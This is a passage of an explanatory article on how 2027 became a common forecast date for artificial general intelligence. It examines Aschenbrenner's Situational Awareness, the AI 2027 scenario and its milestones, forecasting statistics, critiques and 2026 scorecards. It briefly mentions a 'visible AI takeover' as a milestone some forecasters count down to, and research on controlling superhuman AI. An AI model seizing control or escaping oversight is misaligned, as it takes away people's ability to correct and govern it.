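# How 2027 became the popular date for artificial general intelligence

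## What the claim says and how to read a forecast date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that matches skilled people across most cognitive work. Researchers disagree about when anyone will build one, and some doubt it will happen soon. Since 2024, people have used "2027" as shorthand for the view that AGI is close.

Two documents did most to link AGI with 2027. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a book-length essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Ten months later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a story, with specific dates, in which AI systems overtake human programmers and then human researchers during 2027.

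Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a firmer prediction than Kokotajlo and colleagues intended. In a note added to the foreword in November 2025, they said that 2027 had been the single most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later. These views are consistent because the most likely year and the median are different statistics. To interpret a forecast date, a reader needs to know which statistic it is and which machine it refers to.

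### What "AGI" stands for

Aschenbrenner used "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, including his own job and his friends' jobs. He conceded that robotics might take longer and that law and medicine might adopt the technology slowly, but neither mattered much to his argument because he expected automated AI researchers to remove the remaining obstacles. Yet in the same chapter he also described the AGI of 2027 as able to automate basically every job that people can do remotely. This is a larger claim, because a machine could be very good at machine-learning research and still be bad at other remote work, such as tax law.

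Retellings tended to repeat the larger claim and omit the hedge. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, summarised the essay as arguing that technology able to automate complex knowledge work at or above human level "will arrive". Aschenbrenner's own wording partly supports that summary, since he also wrote that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", but in the next paragraph he warned that the error bars were large.

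*AI 2027* uses narrower milestones, the first of which is the superhuman coder (SC). *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a research supplement to the scenario, sets two conditions for it. With 5% of its computing budget, a company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 agents, each doing in a day what the best engineer does in a month. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running.

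In December 2025 AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, replaced this headline milestone with a less demanding one. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the automated coder (AC), which can take over all of a company's coding work but need not do it at 30 times the speed. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a plainer test, which is whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

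The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which also has "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. SAR is the closest of these milestones to Aschenbrenner's AGI.

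The other two concern general ability. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. In its model, AI Futures Project counts a system as a TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Superintelligence (ASI) is a higher threshold, requiring a lead over the best humans that is twice their lead over the median professional.

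"AGI by 2027" can refer to any of these.

| If "AGI" means | then the claim for 2027 is that | When it comes, relative to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | a leading AI company no longer needs human programmers | Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave mid-2032 as his median in December 2025 |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | the same, at 30 times the speed and with 30 times the numbers | No earlier than the AC, since it must do more with the same budget |
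| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | the company no longer needs human researchers either | No earlier than the AC, whose work it must also be able to do |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI can do virtually any expert's cognitive work | Lifland gave January 2035 a few weeks later, about two and a half years after his AC date |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is far beyond the best humans at virtually everything cognitive | Lifland gave a 40% chance that it takes three years or more after the AC |

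AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the word AGI for this reason, though it still uses it loosely for the whole group of milestones. As a column heading in its 2026 tables, "AGI" means TED-AI. An "AGI" date from those tables and Aschenbrenner's 2027 therefore refer to different kinds of AI system.

Wording can affect a forecast even more than the table shows. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The two descriptions sound nearly alike, but the medians are 69 years apart, so respondents probably didn't have a settled date in mind before they were asked.

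Even a single forecaster's record can mix milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) shows how the median AGI forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, had moved since 2018. The November 2020 entry is based on a remark about the "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry on the date when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists these separately among the things people count down to, along with the first effects in the physical world and a visible AI takeover.

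The word "by" in a forecast can also mislead readers about when they will see the technology. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the leading company would develop a superhuman coder internally. The public might see it later, and most employers might see it later still.

### Mode, median and the long tail

Suppose a forecaster has chosen one milestone and divides 100% probability among the years in which it might arrive. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a real forecast.

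| Year of arrival | Probability | Total by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 15% | 41% |
| 2029 | 12% | 53% |
| 2030 | 10% | 63% |
| 2031 | 7% | 70% |
| Later or never | 30% | |

The mode is the year with the highest probability, here 2027. The median is the date when the running total passes 50%, here around the end of September 2029 if that year's 12% is spread evenly. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 her most likely year while giving 74% to the milestone arriving after 2027 or never, so she should turn down an even bet that it will arrive by the end of 2027.

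Her 10th percentile is the date by which she thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, which is early in 2027. Her 90th percentile is after 2031, or doesn't exist if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AGI never arrives. Forecasters often report the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles as an 80% interval.

Forecasts of AGI are usually right-skewed, with a hump near the present and a long tail to the right. In December 2025, for example, Lifland put his 10th percentile for the automated coder at mid-2027, his median at mid-2032 and his 90th percentile at 2085. The 10th percentile is five years before the median, and the 90th is more than fifty years after it.

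Part of the reason is that the milestone cannot arrive in the past but can always arrive later. Aschenbrenner gave another reason in an addendum to his chapter. He argued that we should start with our uncertainty about how much effective compute AGI needs (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms), and derive our uncertainty about the year from that. He expected the industry to increase effective compute tenfold repeatedly this decade, then slow down sharply as spending and chip design ran into limits. AGI comes soon if the present build-up can supply enough effective compute, but otherwise the wait may be very long. Aschenbrenner wrote that people could therefore reasonably disagree about the median, but that their modal year should fall late in this decade or so. His argument supports an early peak in the forecast but doesn't establish how likely AGI is to arrive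 around then.

A small change in a forecast can also move the mode. If two percentage points in the table moved from 2027 to 2028, the mode would move to 2028, but the median would stay at 2029 because the total by the end of 2028 would still be 41%. It is also a mistake to compare last year's mode with this year's median, because our forecaster would seem to have moved from 2027 to 2029 without having changed her mind. AI Futures Project complained in January 2026 that several newspapers had made this kind of comparison with its estimates.

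A median forecast date moves later as time passes without the milestone. If 2026 ends without it, the forecaster must drop the 8% she gave that year and scale up the rest. Her median then moves from September 2029 to about February 2030, although she has learned only that the milestone has not happened yet. Her probability for 2027 rises slightly, from 18% to just under 20%. A shift of a few months over a year is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has found a new reason for doubt.

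### A story, a model and a judgement

A scenario has to date its events, and *AI 2027* uses a year near the peak of its writers' probability distributions rather than their median year. The foreword presents the scenario as their best guess and as "one of many possible futures". The writers worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They also wrote two endings from roughly the same premises, at most one of which can come true.

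This method produces a story in which each step seems likely given the one before, but the whole is improbable. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the last, the full chain has about an 11% chance. The same is true of any detailed scenario. A wrong detail is therefore only weak evidence about the date, and a run of correct details is not enough to confirm it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the supplement on timelines, has made the related complaint that a forecaster cannot easily count how many details of a story came true, or judge how close the others were. But the authors wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, so they are open to criticism if events take a quite different course.

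The numerical forecasts came from models with uncertain inputs, such as how quickly AI systems progress to longer tasks and how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to handle. The forecaster supplies a range for each input. A computer draws one value from every range, calculates the arrival date and repeats this many times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. Half of the simulated dates fall before the median. A shortcut is to set every input to its own median and run the model once.

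The shortcut can give a very different date. Suppose AI developers must clear two obstacles, one after the other. Each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five, independently of the other. The median for each obstacle is one year, so a single run using the medians gives two years. In the full simulation, both obstacles take one year in only 36% of runs. In another 48%, one takes five years and the total is six, so the median total is six years. One of the two models behind *AI 2027* adds up obstacles in a similar way, and most of them have long right tails. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the obstacles tend to be hard or easy together, which reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

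Some inputs have no sensible median. For the other model, Lifland gave a 45% chance that the length of task AI systems can manage would keep doubling at a steady pace, 45% that the doublings would speed up and 10% that they would slow down. A single run can use only one of these. AI Futures Project reports that, with everything else at its median, the model gives January 2027 if the doublings speed up and September 2028 if the pace is steady.

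The forecaster's own view is separate from both figures. The AI Futures Project calls it the all-things-considered forecast, which is the forecaster's distribution after adjusting the model's output for whatever the model leaves out. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes, and partly because training data might run short. Expecting such mistakes had also led him to set his dates later than the model's in April 2025, and he was glad he had when its developers later found faults in it. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides, so a report of only his median would miss the change.

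These adjustments are the hardest part of the forecast to check. An outsider can rerun a model with other inputs, but can only ask Lifland why he allows a year and a half for unknown mistakes rather than five years. The adjusted dates are still a better guide to what the forecasters think, and anyone who quotes a model's raw output as an author's prediction leaves these adjustments out.

### What "no deliberate slowdown" does to a date

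Many of these dates are conditional. The summary chart in Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement assumes no large-scale catastrophe, no serious disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown that governments impose or companies choose. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". (For TED-AI before 2028 the same authors gave between 35% and 65%, so the choice of milestone matters here too.)

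A forecast with a condition of this kind can rate an event as likely even when the forecaster thinks it unlikely overall. Say a forecaster gives 60% to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development, and 30% to a slowdown strong enough to rule that year out. Her unconditional probability is 70% of 60%, or 42%. Both figures reflect her view, but a headline based on the first would mislead readers about what she expects to happen. The gap between them depends on a judgement about politics and corporate behaviour, which a model of AI research does not inform.

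The forecasters hope that the condition will fail. In the November post, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, they call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or pace frontier development if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027. Mowshowitz adds that collective action by companies or governments would lengthen the timelines. If the forecasters' warning works, 2027 will pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody will be able to tell from that whether the forecast was good. A smaller interruption, such as a pause of a few weeks at one company, might or might not count as a substantial deliberate slowdown, and whoever scores the forecast in 2028 will have to decide.

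## The 2024 essay Situational Awareness and its argument for 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties when he wrote the essays that tied AGI to 2027. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, he started at Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, at nineteen. Fortune (2025) reports that he worked for the philanthropic arm of FTX, a now-bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, before spending a year at OpenAI. He worked there on the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than the people supervising them.

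OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He gave his account that June on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises it. He said he had received a formal warning after sending the board a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI gave the memo as a reason for firing him. OpenAI also accused him of leaking sensitive information in a document he had shared outside the company. He denied that it was sensitive and said he had only wanted comments from outside researchers on a piece about safety.

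He published *Situational Awareness* (2024) about two months later. Although he had recently worked at OpenAI, he wrote that he had used only public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". The case for 2027 therefore depends on figures that anyone can check. He also had a financial interest in it, since he launched an investment fund for AGI at the same time.

The series is 165 pages long and has five parts, the first of which contains most of the argument for 2027. The second describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. The third covers the obstacles and dangers, including the cost of giant computing clusters, theft of secrets by China and the difficulty of controlling superintelligence. Aschenbrenner predicts in the fourth part that the US government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028,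 and he asks in the fifth what follows if he is right.

The essay's second part explains why Aschenbrenner focused on automating AI research. He expected tens of millions of AI chips to be in use by 2027. At 2024 prices, they could generate about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, the chips could do the thinking of nearly 200 million people, or 100 million if half the chips were used for experiments. Aschenbrenner thought this workforce could compress ten years of algorithmic progress into one. He accepted that a shortage of chips for experiments would slow the work, but guessed that a million times more research labour would still make progress at least ten times faster.

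### Counting the OOMs

Aschenbrenner estimates how much developers will improve the inputs to their models, then asks what the last improvement of that size achieved. He measures improvements in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Gains from different sources multiply, so their OOMs can be added together. For example, a company with ten times the hardware and an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation has gained a hundredfold, or 2 OOMs, in effective compute.

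Aschenbrenner starts with hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI used about 4×10²¹ arithmetic operations to train GPT-2 in 2019, and between 8×10²⁴ and 4×10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Aschenbrenner puts the increase at 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). That was unusually fast, because GPT-2 had been a small experiment and OpenAI gained about 2 OOMs in one year by using a whole data centre to train GPT-3. Over the previous decade and a half, the largest training runs had grown by roughly 0.5 OOMs a year, mainly because companies spent more, and he projects that this slower rate will continue.

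Better algorithms contribute about as much as growth in computing power. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, researchers cut the computation needed for a given score by about two-thirds each year between 2012 and 2021, which is 0.5 OOMs a year. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty. The leading companies had stopped publishing such figures, so for recent years Aschenbrenner relied partly on the falling price of using their models. He conceded that this evidence is indirect, because a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

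Four years at these rates add two orders of magnitude from hardware and two from algorithms, a total of four, or a factor of 10,000. Aschenbrenner's best guess was about five, or a factor of 100,000.

| | Hardware | Algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 1 to 2 OOMs | 4.5 to 6 OOMs |
| Four years at the trend rates | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Aschenbrenner's range, GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 6 |
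| Aschenbrenner's best guess for the same period | about 3, by subtraction | about 2 | about 5 |

The difference comes from hardware. Aschenbrenner thought another 2 OOMs of hardware growth "very likely" by the end of 2027 and 3 only plausible, yet a total of 5 requires most of the third. His appendix suggests this is because growth is counted from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which gives five and a third years to the end of 2027. At the trend rate, hardware grows by 2.7 OOMs in that time. Adding 2 from algorithms gives 4.7, which rounds to 5. Counting the extra months for algorithms too gives 5.3. So his best guess follows from his rates, but not over the four years he usually mentions.

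Aschenbrenner wanted to show that the industry would repeat the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. His best guess for 2027 exceeds the low estimate of that jump by half an OOM, but the plain four-year sum and the bottom half of his range both fall short of it. On these figures, it is reasonable to expect a repeat, though a smaller jump is also quite possible.

Situational Awareness gives no number for the third ingredient, "unhobbling". This covers changes that get more out of a model without training a bigger one, such as training on human feedback, letting the model work through a problem on a scratchpad or giving it tools. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had tested GPT-4 on multi-step tasks that it had to complete by itself. The base model completed 5% of them, and with better training and tools it completed nearly 40%.

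Aschenbrenner expected further changes of this kind to turn the chatbot into an agent, a system that can complete a project unsupervised. It would learn a company's documents and habits as a new employee does, use a computer as a person does, and think for far longer. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, which is a few minutes' work at 100 tokens a minute. Millions of tokens would equal months of work.

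He also estimated how much training compute longer thinking could replace. A researcher had found that in the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs more computation during play could replace about 1 OOM in training. If the same ratio held for language models, 4 OOMs more thinking could replace about 3 OOMs of training. This would raise his total for 2027 from 5 OOMs to 8, a large increase to base on a result from a board game. He presented it as a possibility and left it out of the count.

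### The school-age scale

Aschenbrenner compared models to children to illustrate what 5 OOMs would achieve. He called GPT-2 a preschooler because it could produce a few plausible sentences and had trouble counting to five. GPT-3 was an elementary schooler because it could write short advertising copy and do very basic arithmetic. GPT-4 was a smart high schooler because it wrote complicated programs and beat most high-school students on their exams. He argued that another jump of the same size would probably produce models that outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field. He remarked that AI was growing up at about three times the speed of a child.

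The argument for 2027 depends on models continuing to improve as effective compute rises, and Aschenbrenner had good evidence for that. Researchers had found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly over some 15 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and OpenAI had shown a steady trend in coding scores over 6. But the argument also assumes that each OOM raises a model by about as many school levels as the one before. The scaling results can't show this, because they measure errors and test scores, and nobody has established how either converts into school levels.

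Three models are also too few to test whether each OOM adds the same amount of ability. Suppose the preschooler is four years old, the elementary schooler eight and the high schooler seventeen. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about 2 OOMs, or two years of childhood per OOM. The step to GPT-4 took between 2.5 and 4 OOMs on Aschenbrenner's estimates, or 2.3 to 3.6 years per OOM. Slightly different ages would change the pattern. A straight line fits, but so do many curves, including some that flatten out before the level of an AI researcher.

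The labels are open to doubt. Kannegieter pointed out that an ordinary high-school student, unlike the models of 2024, can learn to drive and can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. If the models had matched high schoolers, he argued, they would already have been doing far more of the jobs that high schoolers do. Aschenbrenner's answer was that the "raw intelligence" was mostly there and that hobbling caused the remaining failures. This may be true of some failures, but if every failure is explained this way, the scale describes models that did not exist, and it is hard to name a failure that would count against it.

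A deeper problem is that comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler leaves out the preschooler's most impressive ability, which is learning. She picks up new tools, games and social rules all day, and in twenty years she may be doing AI research. GPT-2 could produce a few sentences like hers but had none of this ability. Aschenbrenner's automated researchers, by contrast, read the whole literature, learn from every experiment and accumulate the equivalent of millennia of experience. A capacity for sustained learning has to appear somewhere between the two, and counting orders of magnitude doesn't show where. Aschenbrenner also describes the job of an AI researcher as "fairly straightforward". If so, it's odd that thousands of copies of a smart high schooler could not already do a useful share of it.

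The best reply is that the forecast can do without the children. An AI company doesn't need a machine that develops like a person. It needs one that reads papers, proposes experiments, writes the code and interprets the results, and it can train a model for those tasks directly. Aschenbrenner notes that researchers know this job better than any other and have every incentive to automate it. Models can also learn a good deal from what they are given to read. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a textbook and dictionary supplied with the question. (He acknowledged that models had no equivalent of a person's way of turning such short-term learning into lasting skill.)

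This reply leaves open the possibility of an automated researcher but no longer supports the 2027 date. Without the scale, nothing in the chapter shows that such a system needs 5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4 rather than 8 or 12.

### How firmly he held the date

At his most careful, Aschenbrenner calls it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's or engineer's job by 2027. The abstract for a seminar he gave that September, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), repeats the phrase. He uses the bolder "on course" only later in the chapter.

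Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for his large error bars. Developers might run out of training data and fail to find a way around the shortage. He is more cautious about this than his headlines suggest, and writes of "a very real chance things stall out", in which case language models might still matter as much as the internet did. Unhobbling might also stop at "expert chatbots" that never become coworkers, or the long trends might break. On the other hand, a breakthrough could bring AGI before 2027. In the closing pages he calls his account the "single most likely scenario" for the decade and says he has almost certainly got important parts of it wrong.

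The words "single most likely" make the date a mode, but Aschenbrenner gave no median, distribution over years, or percentage for AGI by 2027 in the series. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* that the four-and-a-half-hour conversation dealt with the consequences of AGI, and that he would take the timelines as given because Patel and Aschenbrenner hadn't discussed them. Readers could therefore take "strikingly plausible" to mean 20% or 60%.

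His timetable at the end of the fourth part has the "endgame" beginning in 2027 or 2028, the intelligence explosion under way in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. Elsewhere he says that going from AGI to superintelligence might take about a year, so AGI could arrive a year or more late without delaying the later stages.

Aschenbrenner argued more carefully for AGI within the decade than for 2027 specifically. He expected effective compute to grow by more than 10 orders of magnitude over the 2020s, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade under Moore's law at its fastest. He expected progress to slow after that. A training cluster would cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion by 2030, and spending could then grow little faster than the economy, at about 2% a year. Most of the talented people who might improve the algorithms would already be working on them.

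Suppose, for example, that a forecaster at the start of 2024 has no idea how much more effective compute AGI requires, and spreads her probability evenly from 0 to 20 OOMs. If the industry adds 1 OOM a year until the end of 2030 and a quarter of an OOM a year after that, she should give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in each year through 2030 and a 1.25% chance in each later year. The most likely years are therefore all before 2031, but 2027 is no more likely than 2026 or 2029, and the total probability by the end of 2027 is only 20%. To single out 2027, Aschenbrenner also has to claim that one more jump will be enough, and that claim depends on the school-age scale.

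### Reasoning, data and reliability

Kannegieter's other objections, which he published in Lawfare in August 2024, concern the abilities a researcher needs. He argued that each obstacle would take new methods and time to overcome, and that Aschenbrenner had allowed for neither. He did not claim that any of the obstacles was permanent.

He thought that language models match patterns and do not reason. GPT-4's arithmetic accuracy never exceeded 10% on numbers with five or more digits, and models trained on "A is B" often failed to infer that B is A. He relied especially on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorised text doesn't help. The best model scored 43% in July 2024, against a human average of 84%.

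This part of Kannegieter's case has not held up well. Within months, OpenAI released o1, the first of a line of models that use much more computation before answering, which is close to what Aschenbrenner had described as part of "unhobbling". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, verified a score of 97.5% on the original set in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Kannegieter had chosen ARC as a test of reasoning beyond the training data, and models have since passed it, though a high score on one kind of puzzle doesn't prove that a model can handle any novelty.

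Kannegieter's argument about data is harder to dismiss. Analysts had estimated that high-quality public text might run out around 2028. By Aschenbrenner's own figures, Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public scrape of the internet contained about 30 trillion with duplicates removed. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but the benefit disappears after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner replied that the companies were working on the problem and that deep learning had overcome every earlier obstacle. Kannegieter called this faith, with some justification. He added that much expertise has never been written down.

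Aschenbrenner's model for a solution was AlphaGo, the program that surpassed the best human Go players by playing millions of games against itself. In Go, however, every game ends with a clear win or loss. Kannegieter noticed that a talk Aschenbrenner cites in this passage points out that most tasks offer no such clear reward. Mathematics and programming come fairly close, because a computer can check a proof or run a test, and much of an AI engineer's work is programming. But feedback on which experiments are worth running may take months and be ambiguous, so a company could automate its engineers well before its researchers.

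Language models also hallucinate, which means they confidently make things up. An agent that builds on its own mistakes will soon produce rubbish. If it makes an error in 1% of steps and never notices, it has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without one. Kannegieter complained that Aschenbrenner mentions hallucinations by name only once in 165 pages. Aschenbrenner did discuss the remedy of training models to check and correct their work, and he suspected that a small amount of training might be enough. Error messages help an agent that runs its own code, but it gets none when it misreads a result.

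Kannegieter, who was not arguing that AGI was very distant, observed that even with a ten-year delay it would arrive well before AI researchers expected. Respondents to a large survey of those researchers had given a 50% chance that work like their own would be automated by around 2060.

### The extrapolations by 2026

The forecasts about money and electricity have been the most accurate. In 2024 Aschenbrenner guessed that the world would invest about $500 billion a year in AI by around 2026, a figure he knew would look outlandish. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone planned $725 billion in capital spending for 2026 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Not all of that is for AI, but other companies and governments are investing too, so the total is at least near his estimate.

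*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which scores the essay's forecasts up to May 2026, finds support for most of the ones about technology and infrastructure. Aschenbrenner had predicted that electricity would limit American data centres more than chips would, and that the companies building them would turn to natural gas despite their climate pledges. By 2026 buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of up to six years, and Meta had ordered ten gas plants for a single planned site. The political forecasts did much worse. The leading laboratories had not merged and there had been no government takeover, though his deadline for these runs to 2028.

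The same scorecard calls his method "unusually well calibrated", but the record can't show this. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and he gave hardly any percentages. His successes also weren't independent, because shortages of power and orders for gas plants were likely once companies had decided to spend this much. These successes show that the build-up he expected took place, which was the easier half of the argument.

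The build-up has had mixed results for the models. *Retrospective Book Review*, written in autumn 2025 by a reader who had gone through the essay with friends, found Aschenbrenner wrong so far about base models, which developers get from sheer scale before any unhobbling. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's larger successor to GPT-4, was a disappointment. Epoch AI attributed this to developers moving computation from initial training to later stages, and expected the growth of training runs to resume with GPT-6. The reviewer thought Aschenbrenner was "looking quite good" on unhobbling, and judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to be at least as big an advance as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5.

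The reviewer also recalculated the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and got a factor of 21,000, or 4.3 OOMs, while Aschenbrenner's lowest figure was 4.5. This correction helps his argument, because a smaller jump would take less growth to repeat. Four years of growth at the trend rates would come within 0.3 OOMs of repeating it. Outsiders still can't tell how far along the industry is, because the companies don't disclose their algorithmic gains.

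Models have met Aschenbrenner's predictions about exams. He expected them to "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026, or "many college graduates" in the version the reviewer quotes. The reviewer wrote that models had plainly done so in homework and examinations. The hardest benchmark Aschenbrenner mentioned was GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. When he wrote, the best model scored about 60% and specialists in the relevant field scored about 80%. He expected models to master it within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports scores of 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

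The forecast for 2027 was about work, though, where progress came later. In autumn 2025 the reviewer reported that agents sent to do a job on the open internet mostly fell "on their face", and took this as the best reason to doubt that the climb from high schooler to PhD was real. The agents then improved quickly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

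Sixteen hours is two working days. The remote worker Aschenbrenner described for 2027 would work independently for weeks to complete a project, and an employer would want it to succeed much more than half the time. The gap is large, but much smaller than in 2024, when he thought a model could sustain a few minutes of coherent work.

The reviewer was unsure whether Aschenbrenner should be considered right if the jump arrives by the end of 2027 but nearly all of it comes from unhobbling. Aschenbrenner would have been right about the date and the kind of system. But the straight trend lines he asked readers to trust were for effective compute, and he had no such line for unhobbling.

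## How the date reached Washington and the AI laboratories, June 2024 to March 2025

The essays came out in June 2024 with a long interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, whose host, Dwarkesh Patel, put the year in the title. Miessler (2024), in *Podcast Summary*, recorded on 5 June that the YouTube title began with "2027 AGI". In February 2025 the title on the podcast's website still put the race between the United States and China first and "2027 AGI" second, though the year now comes first there too. None of these titles includes Aschenbrenner's hedge, "strikingly plausible", and Patel's one-line description was even blunter: "unhobblings + scaling = 2027 AGI".

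In the conversation itself, Aschenbrenner gave a later and looser date. He told Patel that models would be as smart as the smartest experts by "2027-2028", and his best guess was that "true AGI" would come with a training cluster drawing about 10 gigawatts of power. He expected the largest cluster to grow tenfold every two years, from 100 megawatts in 2024 to 1 gigawatt in 2026 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. At that rate, the largest cluster in 2027 would draw only about 3 gigawatts. When Patel placed the 10-gigawatt cluster in 2027, Aschenbrenner corrected him to 2028 but added that it might come sooner.

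His date also depended on unhobbling, and he guessed that turning chatbots into agents would take "between six months and three years". At the far end of that range, agents would arrive in June 2027, leaving half the year for everything else. The interview therefore supports "2027 or 2028, if unhobbling goes well" better than it supports its title.

Axios kept more of Aschenbrenner's caution. In June 2024 it published *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, a list of ten takeaways. One quotes him calling it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. The next quotes his flat statement that by 2027 people would have something like a coworker instead of a chatbot. He had written both, so an accurate summary could convey either level of confidence. Axios also noted that he was an AI investor and that most experts did not expect AGI to develop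 out of the language models of the time.

In September Aschenbrenner presented the essays at Stanford University in a conversation with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The abstract for the event again uses the phrase "strikingly plausible", but for AGI in general rather than for the researcher's job. It states his prediction of a government AGI project without a hedge.

The New Atlantis retold Aschenbrenner's argument for general readers in early 2025. It kept his phrase but added that he was quite possibly wrong, and argued that an unlikely but dangerous outcome can still deserve attention. This is a sensible way to use the date, because it doesn't require 2027 to be the most likely year or even a likely one. But the article also said he thought AGI would take a trillion dollars a year and at least 20% of American electricity. In the interview, he had given those figures for the 2030 cluster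 and had expected AGI from a cluster using a tenth of the power. The article then compared the trillion dollars with Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that President Trump had just announced, and concluded that the industry was not on trend. The shortfall would have looked much less serious if measured against the smaller cluster.

Writers quoted the phrase when they had room, but the essays also spread through social media posts that had no room for it. Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, shared them, so they had reached someone very close to the next president. Her post is poor evidence that anyone in the coming administration had adopted the date.

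### The fund

Aschenbrenner also talked in the interview about his investment fund, Situational Awareness LP. Its first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

Aschenbrenner told Patel he was "so bearish" on start-ups that build products around existing models, because he expected a drop-in remote worker to make those products pointless before most customers had finished installing them. He expected the largest technology companies to keep spending if AI brought in about $100 billion a year. Microsoft Office had some 300 million subscribers, he said, and selling a third of them a $100-a-month add-on would bring in $120 billion a year. Patel thought that was a lot to charge a third of Office's customers, and Aschenbrenner replied that the price equals only a few hours of an office worker's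 time.

An investor who bought shares in chipmakers and power companies because of the essays could make a great deal of money from the construction boom even if AGI arrived in 2035 or never. Good returns would therefore be weak evidence for the 2027 date.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (dated from the letter to congressional leaders in its *2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). The proposal is the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the full report. Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give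 AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts orders for them ahead of others at American factories.

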